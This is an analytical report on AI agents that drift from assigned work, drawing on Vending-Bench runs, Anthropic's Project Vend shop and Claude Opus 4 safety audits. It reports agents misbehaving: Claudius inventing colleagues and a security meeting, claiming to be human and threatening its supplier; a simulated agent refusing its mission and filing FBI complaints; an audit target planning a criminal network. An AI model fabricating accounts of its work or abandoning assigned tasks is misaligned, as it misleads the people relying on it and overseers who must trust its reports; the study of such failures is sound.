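# AI agents that drift from assigned work into philosophical and spiritual talk

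## What it means for an agent to drift off its task

In 2025, staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sometimes woke to find that two AI agents running a small office shop had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company had opened the channel between the agents, Claudius and its manager Seymour Cash, so that Claudius could report on the business.

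Off-task drift is an agent's gradual departure from assigned work that it has not finished. Since early 2025, developers and researchers have described agents that wrote about consciousness, announced their triumphs in increasingly grand terms, or mistook themselves for people with bodies when they should have been working. Companies now leave agents to run for hours or longer, so it matters how unreliable drift makes them and how it compares with more ordinary failures, such as wrong orders and false reports of success.

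### How an agent works

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces a continuation. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, gives it tools and a goal, and lets it choose its next steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents similarly, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

The harness is the software around the model. It places the instructions at the start of the text, offers tools such as web search or a message channel, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The same model may behave well in one harness and badly in another.

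The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including its own earlier output. Its size is fixed, so a long job produces more text than it can hold, and models recall its contents less accurately as it fills. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the harness starts a fresh window from the summary. Many agents also keep notes in files and read them back after a reset. A Claude agent playing Pokémon used such notes to keep tallies across thousands of game steps. Some information is still lost because it is hard to know which details later steps will need, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* acknowledges.

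A long-horizon task is a job that takes an agent hundreds or thousands of steps, over hours to months. Length alone makes failure more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple calculation. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance of t faultless steps is p^t, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 690 at 99.9%. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how even rare mistakes can make a long task likely to fail.

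In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages while they work on the same job or related ones. Anthropic built one for programming in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator worked for several hours and passed written material from one session to the next. Each agent receives messages from the others as more text in its context window.

### Why an agent's output becomes its input

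Suppose an agent's job is to restock an office fridge. The harness sends the model its instructions and the stock count. The model writes a request for a supplier's prices, and the harness fetches them, adds the request and the prices to the text, and sends the whole text back. On the next pass, the model compares prices and ends with a remark about the quiet joy of keeping people fed. The harness adds that remark to the text too, and nothing marks it as a digression. On the following pass, the model is continuing a text in which an agent muses about joy, so it is slightly more likely to make another such remark. If the agent also copies the remark into its notes, the remark can remain after the next compaction.

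Experiments support the general mechanism. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, then edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected.

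Goal drift is a measured decline in how strongly an agent pursues its original goal over a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, were the first to study it systematically. Their agents managed a stock portfolio with one goal, such as low carbon emissions, while receiving messages in the simulation that promoted another, such as profit. The main score measures how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that serve the original goal falls below the share in an undisturbed run. If it drops from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. To look for the cause, the researchers replaced the agents' earlier turns with random strings. Drift grew with the number of random strings, but padding of the same length made from a single repeated token had much less effect. They concluded that agents copy the patterns in their context, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion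 were not statistically significant.

Newer models are better at resisting drift. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift*, every recent model they tested kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But several of them continued to drift when they took over a run in which a weaker model had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

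These experiments concern sums and share purchases. It is an inference that mystical prose leads to more of itself in the same way, and the best support for it comes from studies of conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use "attractor" to mean a stable set of behaviours that conversations settle into regardless of topic. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. When a model debated itself, the debates ended in a range of style and content peculiar to that model, whatever the topic. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss attractor", Anthropic's name for the gratitude, mystical language and near-silence that conversations between Claude models tend towards. It also appears in other models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a model classified the phases of dialogues. By its classification,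 dialogues of Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the attractor within their first half and stayed there, as did those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the experiments of *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other, starting from a seed sentence and no instructions. Many of the conversations became repetitive and stayed that way. Such exchanges seem to amplify whatever tendencies a model already has, and spiritual talk is one of several possible results.

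### What a human user changes

In an ordinary chat, every second message comes from a person, so the model regularly receives text it did not write, usually with a request. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured the effect of such messages on three open models. It located a direction in the models' internal activity that runs from the helpful assistant at one end to characters unlike an assistant, such as hermits and ghosts, at the other. Where a reply fell on this scale depended mainly on the latest user message, and much less on where the previous reply had fallen. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models near the assistant end, while philosophical conversation about AI and demands that the model reflect on its own workings drew them away. Other models played the users in these tests, but the results suggest that a person who asks a practical question, such as whether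 a delivery has arrived, interrupts an agent's drift, and that one who asks what it is like to be an agent may speed it up.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, and on complex tasks the agent paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Philosophical digression is not among the five most common reasons, but these cover only about two thirds of the cases, and drift has the least time to build up in closely supervised sessions.

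An agent that runs overnight gets no such visits. Another agent may work alongside it, but that is a weaker check, especially if both run on the same model and share the same tendencies. Of the 3,211 failed multi-agent runs in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 62.1% contained a wrong framing that persisted after correction, and 59.6% contained premature agreement. These percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often such systems fail.

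A supervising agent can help if its developers train it to supervise. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) placed a small model over a team of search agents and let it intervene at every handover. Without special training, the model lowered the team's average score by about 7 points, but with training it raised the score by about 5.

### Five behaviours that reports run together

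Accounts of strange agent behaviour tend to put quite different things under one heading.

| Behaviour | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Spiritual drift | The agent leaves unfinished work, and what it writes instead is reflective, mystical or about consciousness. | With forty invoices still open, a bookkeeping agent writes to its colleague about the oneness of all ledgers. |
| Identity confusion | The agent writes as if it were something it is not, such as a human with a body. | A delivery agent promises to bring the parcel round in person after lunch. |
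| Escalation | Language grows grander or more urgent as agents respond to their own and each other's messages. | Two sales agents call the sale of three pens "strong", then "historic", then "a turning point for commerce". |
| Ordinary distraction | The agent takes up another piece of work, or stays too long on one part of its own. | An agent with a report due by noon spends the morning on a new template for reports. |
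| Idle reflection | The agent has no work left, and fills its remaining turns with reflective talk. | An agent that has sent its last email, but whose harness still calls it every minute, composes verses about waiting. |

Only spiritual drift and ordinary distraction are off-task by definition. An agent can mistake itself for a human and still process every order correctly, at least until it promises to do something physical. Escalation can stay on topic throughout, as when an agent describes sales figures in superlatives. Idle reflection wastes only computing time.

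The behaviours can also occur together, as in the overnight messages of Claudius and Seymour Cash, which combined mystical vocabulary with mounting congratulation over revenue. Identity confusion and spiritual language may share a cause. *The Assistant Axis* reports that a model claimed to have been born in São Paulo when its internal activity was altered to push it away from the assistant end of the paper's scale. Stronger pushes tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose. This does not show that a working agent would slide from one state into the other without such intervention.

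Ordinary distraction gets the least publicity, though engineers treat it as routine. A standard catalogue of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, summarised in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), lists "task derailment" as one of 14 types, alongside failures such as missing stopping conditions and poor checking of results. Shen and colleagues trace much of this distraction to a temporary subgoal that displaces the overall goal through steps that each look reasonable. In their example, a search agent identifies the actress it needs on its first search, then runs three more on the same film. Goal drift, as measured in the trading experiments, differs from distraction because the agent keeps trading but its trades come to serve the wrong goal.

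Idle reflection is harder to identify than it seems, because an agent may stop before its work is done. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, a habit that was gone in Claude Opus 4.5. Whatever an agent writes after stopping early will look like idle reflection, even though its task is unfinished.

### Five questions for every case

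To judge what an episode says about reliability, one has to ask:

- Had someone assigned the agent a job, and was it unfinished?
- How often did the drift occur, and in how many runs?
- How long did it last?
- What work did it cost?
- What ended it?

An agent's transcript, the record of everything it wrote and did in a run, can be misleading about the state of the job. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent may also write pages about eternity while its orders go out on time, or file sober progress reports on work that it never did.

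Striking examples of drift are most misleading about how often it happens. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on scheming AI by comparing it to the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, which relied on anecdotes such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing. Both problems also apply to reports of drift. People repeat the story of the night when agents talked about transcendence and ignore the nights they spent counting stock. A conversation partner can also cue the behavior, which may have happened in the May 2025 audits, when Claude Opus 4 turned to spiritual talk while another model was testing it.

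Even a rare fault will produce a memorable transcript if agents run for long enough. If an agent had a 1% chance of drifting each night, independent of other nights, the chance of at least one episode in a hundred nights would be 63%. An operator who saw only that one transcript could not tell whether the agent drifts that rarely or every week.

Measuring how long drift lasts requires the harness's timestamps, since agents can exchange dozens of messages within minutes and any time an agent states is itself model output. Measuring how much work is lost requires a comparison with similar runs that stayed on task, such as the undisturbed baseline of Arike and colleagues. A shop may lose very little if its agent drifts at three in the morning, when there are no customers. How the drift ends also matters, because an agent that returns to work unaided needs far less supervision than one that continues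 until somebody comes in the next morning. A published excerpt may not show which happened, since it may stop because the agent went back to work, a person stepped in, the harness reached its limit, or whoever published it had shown enough.

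## February to April 2025: a simulated business and a real shop run by agents

In February 2025 Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI systems, released *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending machine business for agents to run (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The company's founders wanted to measure how well a model keeps to a long job, so they chose easy tasks: ordering snacks, filling the machine, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The tasks don't get harder over time, so if a model can do each of them in the first week but not in the third, the failure must come from the length of the job or from something that happened along the way.

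### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine in its place. It can search the web, read and write email, and check its storage and bank balance. For physical work, it instructs a second agent, which fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates what customers buy based on price, weather and day of the week. No person takes part. If the agent writes without calling a tool, the harness sends it a fixed reminder to continue its mission.

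A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it can save notes in three kinds of database. Its score is its net worth at the end, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

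Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each of nine models. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did the same job for five hours through a chat interface.

| Who ran the business | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Mean share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
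| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than two and a half times the human's result, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst. In its best run, the agent tracked each product's daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human had missed. All five runs used the same model, harness and instructions, so nobody could have predicted a run's result from its setup.

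The human comparison is weak because it includes only one run, which can't show how much human results vary. The evidence that people would fail less often is mainly the participant's own opinion that bankruptcy was very unlikely.

### How one run came to the FBI

Most of the failures began when the agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. When it orders goods, it receives an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it tells the second agent to move the goods from storage to the machine. If they haven't arrived yet, the second agent reports an error. The first agent could solve the problem by checking again that evening.

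In the shortest Sonnet run, about 18 simulated days long, the agent treated the errors as a system failure. It had also misread the rules and wrote as though the business would end after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts for a support team that did not exist. It then wrote to an executive team, also nonexistent, and at message 245 it sent formal notice that the business was closing.

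The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. The agent's context now contained both the closure notice it had written and a charge that made no sense if the business had closed. The agent complained of unauthorized fees, and at message 359 it addressed a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the harness sent its usual reminder, the agent refused to continue, saying that the business was dead and its assets now belonged to the FBI.

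Then, at message 411, the agent produced what looked like an entry in a federal crime database that listed attempts to "continue non-existent mission" as possible criminal activity. At message 430 it issued a notice of "universal constants", declaring that the business was "metaphysically impossible" and that its quantum state had collapsed. By message 471 the agent was describing its own silence in brackets. The last message, number 1,076, was empty.

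CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* confirms that the emails to the FBI were never sent, although it attributes them to Claudius, the agent that later ran Anthropic's office shop. In Latent Space's 2026 podcast interview *Reality*, Petersson recalled that nobody had programmed the simulated FBI to reply, and that the agent's language became more extreme as it received no answer.

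The crime entry listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still "under attack". The lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run was also $476, so the direct loss seems to have been twelve days of fees. The agent lost far more by not running the business, since the average Sonnet run ended about $1,740 higher. But it had already abandoned the business by the closure notice, 185 messages before it wrote about the laws of physics, so the metaphysics cannot have caused the failure.

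### Other runs that turned legalistic or existential

A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its storage once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. The goods later arrived, but the agent kept emailing the supplier every day. It first threatened legal action in 30 days, then shortened the deadline until it was giving one second's notice. It claimed $30,926.50 in damages, then $54,520.50, and added the word "nuclear" to its plans for a small claims case, followed by "quantum" and "beyond infinity". Meanwhile, the daily fee used up the agent's money.

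This is almost purely escalation, and the agent stayed on the subject of its missing order throughout. Only a simulated supplier provoked it, and the agent dismissed the supplier's answers as evasive.

A run by Gemini 2.0 Flash comes closer to spiritual drift. At message 245 the agent wrote that its business had failed. By message 970 it was begging the harness for something to do, and offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. In its next message it asked whether it was "just a collection of algorithms", trapped in a digital prison. The case meets the definition because the job was unfinished and the agent was writing about its own existence, but it had stopped working some 700 messages earlier because of another misunderstood delivery.

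It is also one of the few published cases in which an agent recovered by itself. Around message 1,000, the agent began writing a story about "the agent", a listless character who sighs and checks his inbox. Because the story included checking the inbox, the agent read its own email. At message 1,081, it noticed that the delivery notice was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine filled and made some sales. More than 800 messages had passed since it gave up, a large part of the 2,000-message run, but an agent that had kept giving sober refusals might never have checked its email.

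Other runs failed without any such language. The worst o3-mini run began with the same delivery mistake. Later, instead of calling the tool to move to the next day, the agent only wrote that it would do so, and it kept this up for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Its prose was calm and businesslike, and it wasted more of its run than Gemini 2.0 Flash did. In the second-shortest Sonnet run, the agent got distracted in an ordinary way: it blamed poor sales on the machine's location and looked for permits and a tax number for a new site. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

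Backlund and Petersson print excerpts from a handful of runs and mention that several others went off course in similar ways. They do not count how many became legalistic or reflective, so the paper doesn't show how common either was. It does show that the same error about deliveries led to very different kinds of talk. A better stock check would have prevented more of these failures than any rule about tone.

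### Whether a full context window was to blame

Full context windows do not seem to have caused the breakdowns. For each of nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which the agent's 30,000-token window filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling until day 102 on average, although its window was full by day 51. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, more than three weeks before its window was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

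That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context window on day 111. The other eight pairs of dates have a correlation of about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are also identical to the cent, which suggests that they come from one run rather than five. But even a high correlation would not show that a full window causes agents to stop selling. An agent that uses many messages per simulated day fills its window and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days, which makes both dates earlier.

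The 30,000-token window was far below the models' limits, which ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, and performance declined even in those with 10,000. Together with the long gap in Sonnet's case and the early failure in Haiku's, these results rule out the simple account that an agent works well until its window fills up and then breaks down.

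It doesn't rule out subtler effects of memory. If the agent keeps repeating a false belief, that belief can stay in the context window after the email that would have corrected it has dropped out. The window's contents may also matter more than how full it is. Closure notices can take up the same 30,000 tokens as stock counts, but only the notices give the model text about a closed business to continue.

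Backlund, one of the founders, later told Latent Space that the main takeaway was almost that very full context windows "crashed the models", at a time when developers were not yet training for long contexts. The founders' own figures do not support so broad a claim. One of the interviewers suggested an explanation that fits the FBI run better: the agent tries to quit, sees another charge and tries again, so it reads the same contradiction dozens of times.

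The fee was probably not essential. When Backlund and Petersson set it to zero for GPT-4o mini, the agent sold no more than before and tended to get stuck skipping from one day to the next. Newer models are better at staying in business, and Backlund says they now regularly survive the full simulated year of a successor test. That test adds suppliers who act against the agent's interests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

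### A real shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic, already a customer of Andon Labs, gave the company space in its San Francisco office for a physical version. Andon's founders told Latent Space that they built the first version in about three days, using almost the same code with the simulated parts swapped out. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. In this first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. The founders remember the model as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic names 3.7 in its later report as well.

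The instructions gave Claudius a name, an email address, a home office and a vending machine to own and run at a profit. They also included the line "You are a digital agent". Under the instructions, people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee. Claudius could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also kept notes, including on cash flow.

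Some of what Claudius was told was untrue. Anthropic explains that the email tool could not send real emails and that Andon Labs posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried from the start to make Claudius misbehave.

In Vending-Bench an agent could go for a thousand messages without hearing from a person, while Claudius heard from people all the time and could ask Andon Labs questions for free. If contact with people were enough to keep an agent's beliefs about itself accurate, Claudius's should have stayed accurate.

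### 31 March to 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a made-up conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services."

The exchange went on into the night. According to Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*, Claudius complained about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an Andon Labs employee and claimed to have phoned the company's main office. Backlund answered that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call, since the company had no main office. Claudius then wrote that it had been to Andon Labs' headquarters in person. In Anthropic's account, it said it had gone there to sign their first contract. It gave the address as 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's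 home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

By the morning of 1 April, Claudius was telling customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius responded with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius later used the date, April Fool's Day, to explain its claim to be human. Its private notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, where it was supposedly told that it had been modified to believe it was a real person as a joke. Claudius had invented the meeting, as it had invented Sarah. It gave this explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop. The episode lasted at most a day and a half from the first invention to the last.

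By then, people had corrected Claudius at least three times, about Sarah, the phone call and the clothes, and each time it made a further claim to defend the earlier one. Unlike those claims, the April Fool's story seems to have let Claudius continue without contradicting its history or its instructions, because it explained the strange messages already in the record and allowed Claudius to be a language model again. This interpretation fits the order of events. If it is right, the recovery rested on a false report that stayed in the agent's notes.

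Nothing in the episode was spiritual. Claudius wrote about restocking, contracts, deliveries and office clothing, and even its emails to security concerned a practical worry. It had a false belief about what it was but kept trying to serve customers. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent in Vending-Bench, by contrast, had a fair idea of what it was when it asked whether it was a collection of algorithms, but it had stopped doing its job. The overnight talk of transcendence between Claudius and its manager came in the second phase of Project Vend, which used newer models and a different setup.

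### What may have caused the identity confusion

Anthropic mentions the misleading features of the setup as one possible cause. Claudius had discovered some of them, including that its messages went through Slack although its instructions had described email. An agent that finds one instruction false has some reason to doubt the others, including the line that called it digital. The instructions also gave it an owner's role and a home office, and in most of the text a model learns from, someone with those things has a body and can attend a signing.

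This explanation doesn't account for the timing. The name, the office and the pretend email were there from the beginning, yet Anthropic reports only one such episode in about a month. The setup may have made the confusion more likely, but something else must have triggered it on 31 March.

The other main possible explanation is the length of the run. Anthropic sees the episode as an example of how unpredictable models are when they work with long contexts. A month of trading did not fit in the context window, so Claudius relied on its own notes and could not always check them against the original messages. But if length alone were the cause, Claudius would be expected to get worse as the run continued, and Anthropic describes it as behaving normally again on 2 April.

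It may be more useful to consider the invention of Sarah separately from what followed, because it needs no special explanation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers similar shops at several companies. One agent, running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, made up the names of four colleagues when a customer asked who set its prices. According to the report, agents can make such false statements when the correct information no longer fits in the context window or when they don't check a claim with their tools. Most of the agents apologized when caught.

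Claudius defended itself instead, possibly because models tend to continue their own text. Once its context contained a meeting with Sarah, then a phone call, then a visit to sign a contract, the most consistent author of those messages was a person. The blazer follows from that. The Vending-Bench agent that declared its business closed had similarly built on an early error. Nobody has tested this explanation on Claudius, and it leaves unclear why Claudius's other inventions, such as a false payment account, led to nothing similar.

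Anthropic says none of the behaviour was an April Fool's joke, and the timing supports this, since the trouble began on the afternoon of 31 March. The holiday could still have influenced what Claudius wrote the next morning if it saw the date, and a prank would also explain why the behaviour ended so neatly.

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion and is not entirely sure how Claudius recovered. That November, CBS News asked Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, the group that stress-tests its models, how the agent came to think that it wore a blazer and tie. Graham replied, "we just genuinely don't know." A single episode in a single run provides little evidence. Finding the cause would require repeating the same month many times, sometimes with an honest setup and sometimes without, and no such repetitions are on record.

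### What the shop lost

The shop lost money over the month, and the published losses came from its everyday trading. Tungsten cubes caused the largest losses. One employee asked for a cube of this very dense metal as a joke, others then asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost.

| Failure | What happened | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Underpricing | Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. | 17% of the shop's net worth on one day in April, according to Lewis-Kraus |
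| False discount claim | An employee said that Claudius had already promised a discount. | $200, according to CBS News |
| Missed sale | A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius merely noted the request. | About $85 in profit |
| Invented payment details | For a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. | No figure |
| Identity confusion | Claudius claimed to be a person, threatened to replace Andon Labs and tried to alert security. | No figure, and no lost sale mentioned |

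The ordinary failures also lasted longer than the identity confusion, which was over by the second day and did not come back. Claudius handed out discount codes to employees who asked, let others claim the same reductions afterwards, and gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

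Anthropic attributes much of the everyday trouble to training that makes Claude too willing to please and to a lack of suitable tools. These causes are easier to fix than an unexplained loss of identity. In the second phase, for instance, Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item.

The invented payment account is perhaps the most instructive comparison because it was as fabricated as Sarah but sounded normal. Customers would know at once that something was wrong if the shopkeeper said it was wearing a red tie, but they might send money to a plausible account name without suspecting anything.

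There is no figure for what the identity episode cost, but several people spent part of two days arguing with the agent. They were patient because they were running an experiment. An outside supplier might have taken the agent's threat to leave seriously, and a real security team would have had to read its emails. A trial of one small shop could not measure Anthropic's larger concern, which is that many businesses could one day rely on agents built on similar models, and these might go wrong at the same time for similar reasons.

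## May 2025: Claude Opus 4 turns spiritual during safety tests

Vending-Bench and the office shop produced transcripts of agents drifting, but no figure for how often it happens. An early figure came from safety tests of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's report on the tests, the *System Card* (2025), about 13% of certain test conversations entered the spiritual bliss attractor within 50 turns. The models in these conversations had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful.

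That seems to mean that spiritual talk took over about one job in eight, but whether it did depends on how the tests worked and how much of each job was left when the talk changed.

### How an automated audit works

An automated audit is a safety test in which one model, the auditor, converses with another, the target, to draw out bad behaviour. A researcher starts it with a short instruction, for example to test whether the target will evade its own safeguards when given the chance. The auditor then works alone, and its messages reach the target as if a human user had written them.

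The auditor can do several things that an ordinary user can't. It writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the conversation. It can also write the first words of the target's reply, which the target must then continue. It can offer the target fictional tools and make up their results. When one approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another. A target that appears to be managing a drug company's records may therefore be reading only text written by another model.

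Anthropic's researchers wrote 207 starting instructions and ran them against each new generation of models. Many set up temptation or pressure. Some asked the two models to talk freely as AI systems, and some were deliberately bizarre, such as one that restricted the target to a few meaningless symbols. Conversations usually lasted 32 turns, 16 for each model, but the researchers ran a subset to 100. A third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on ten scales, including how dangerous, how deceptive and how bizarre the target's behaviour had been.

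The auditors were also versions of Claude, mostly a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The team used it because an auditor sometimes has to write harmful material to test the target. So although the auditor appeared to the target as a human user, the audits were conversations between two related models, and either could have started the drift.

### From a criminal plan to Buddhist verse

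Anthropic illustrates the 13% with one audit, in which the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. It published three short excerpts, all from Claude's side of the conversation. In the early one, Claude plans the first phase of a criminal network, with hidden servers and disguised payments. In the middle one, it writes about the "profound beauty" of having understood "the system", which it says never meant to control "us" for ever, only to help "us" grow until control became unnecessary. In the late one, it writes the characters for one, nothing and emptiness, then a few lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path, and ends with "Tathagata", a title of the Buddha, and a small circle.

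The middle excerpt is the most informative because it shows the change under way. Claude still seems to be discussing the scenario, but it treats the matter as settled, writing that by understanding the system "we've fulfilled its purpose". Claude may have had nothing left to do, or it may have been making an excuse to leave the job unfinished. The excerpts don't show which, because they have no turn numbers and omit everything the auditor wrote.

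Anthropic found the same state far more often when Claude Opus 4 had no assigned task. In a study of the model's possible welfare, researchers connected two copies and let them do as they liked. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By turn 30, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared in each of 200 such conversations, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

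### Whether the work was already over

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave a mundane explanation for the shift to spiritual talk. The researchers had set the conversations to run for a fixed number of turns, so an auditor that finished its assigned task early filled the remaining turns by talking with the target more open-endedly. Some of these conversations then moved from hostility to gratitude, then to awe, and finally to joyful declarations about the perfection of all things. In Vending-Bench, too, the harness kept prompting an agent that treated its work as finished.

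If this is what usually happened, much of the 13% is idle reflection rather than abandoned work. Other remarks from the company support this reading. Kyle Fish, who ran the two-Claude experiments, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that models in the audits would "play out their initial roles" and only then move towards the blissful state. Bowman and Fish describe a similar order for conversations on any subject in *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview with the magazine Asterisk. The models reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and then continue into bliss.

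The best evidence comes from a variation on the free conversations in which Anthropic let either copy of Claude end the exchange. One of them typically did so after about seven turns. These short conversations also covered consciousness and closed with profuse thanks, but they usually stopped before the mantras and the silence. The mystical phase seems to need a harness that keeps a conversation going after the models would have ended it.

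Bowman describes a pattern but gives no count, so it is unclear how much of the drift happened after the auditor had finished its task. The auditor also decided for itself when the task was done, and agents often stop too soon. Suppose a human tester would have tried ten ways of tempting the target, but the auditor tried two, stopped, and began to discuss the nature of mind. It would then have drifted from an unfinished job, even though its transcript would look like harmless chatter after work.

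The target's position is different because its job was fictional and lasted only as long as the auditor kept up the fiction. If the auditor, posing as an employer, stops asking about the accounts and starts asking about awareness, a target that follows is going along with its user. Claude Opus 4 abandoned an assigned job only if it turned to mystical talk while the auditor was still asking for the work.

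Claude Opus 4 therefore abandoned at most 13% of these audits for spiritual talk within 50 turns, and the true share is probably well below that. Measuring it would require marking the turn at which each auditor finished and counting the conversations that turned spiritual before then. A simpler test would be to rerun the audits with an auditor that could end the conversation. If the share fell almost to zero, nearly all of the original 13% was filler after the auditor had finished. Anthropic's report contains neither result.

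### What 13% in 50 turns would mean for a longer run

It is tempting to extend the figure to longer jobs. The simplest way is to assume that a conversation has the same chance p of tipping into the blissful state on every turn. If 13% tip within 50 turns, 87% do not:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.87, so p = 1 − 0.87^(1/50) ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28% per turn.

A run of 500 turns is ten such stretches. The chance of getting through all ten without drifting is 0.87^10, or about 25%, so about 75% of runs would drift. An agent that drifted this often would be too unreliable to leave unattended on long jobs.

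The result depends on what counts as a turn. Anthropic's description of the audits counts messages from both models, so 50 turns would include only 25 messages from Claude. An agent that wrote 500 messages would then have gone through 1,000 turns, and the same formula would give 94%. It is also unclear which conversations the 13% covers. An ordinary audit stopped at turn 32, so it could not have drifted at turn 45. Either the 13% comes from the longer runs, whose number Anthropic does not give, or it includes many conversations that ended before they had a full chance to drift.

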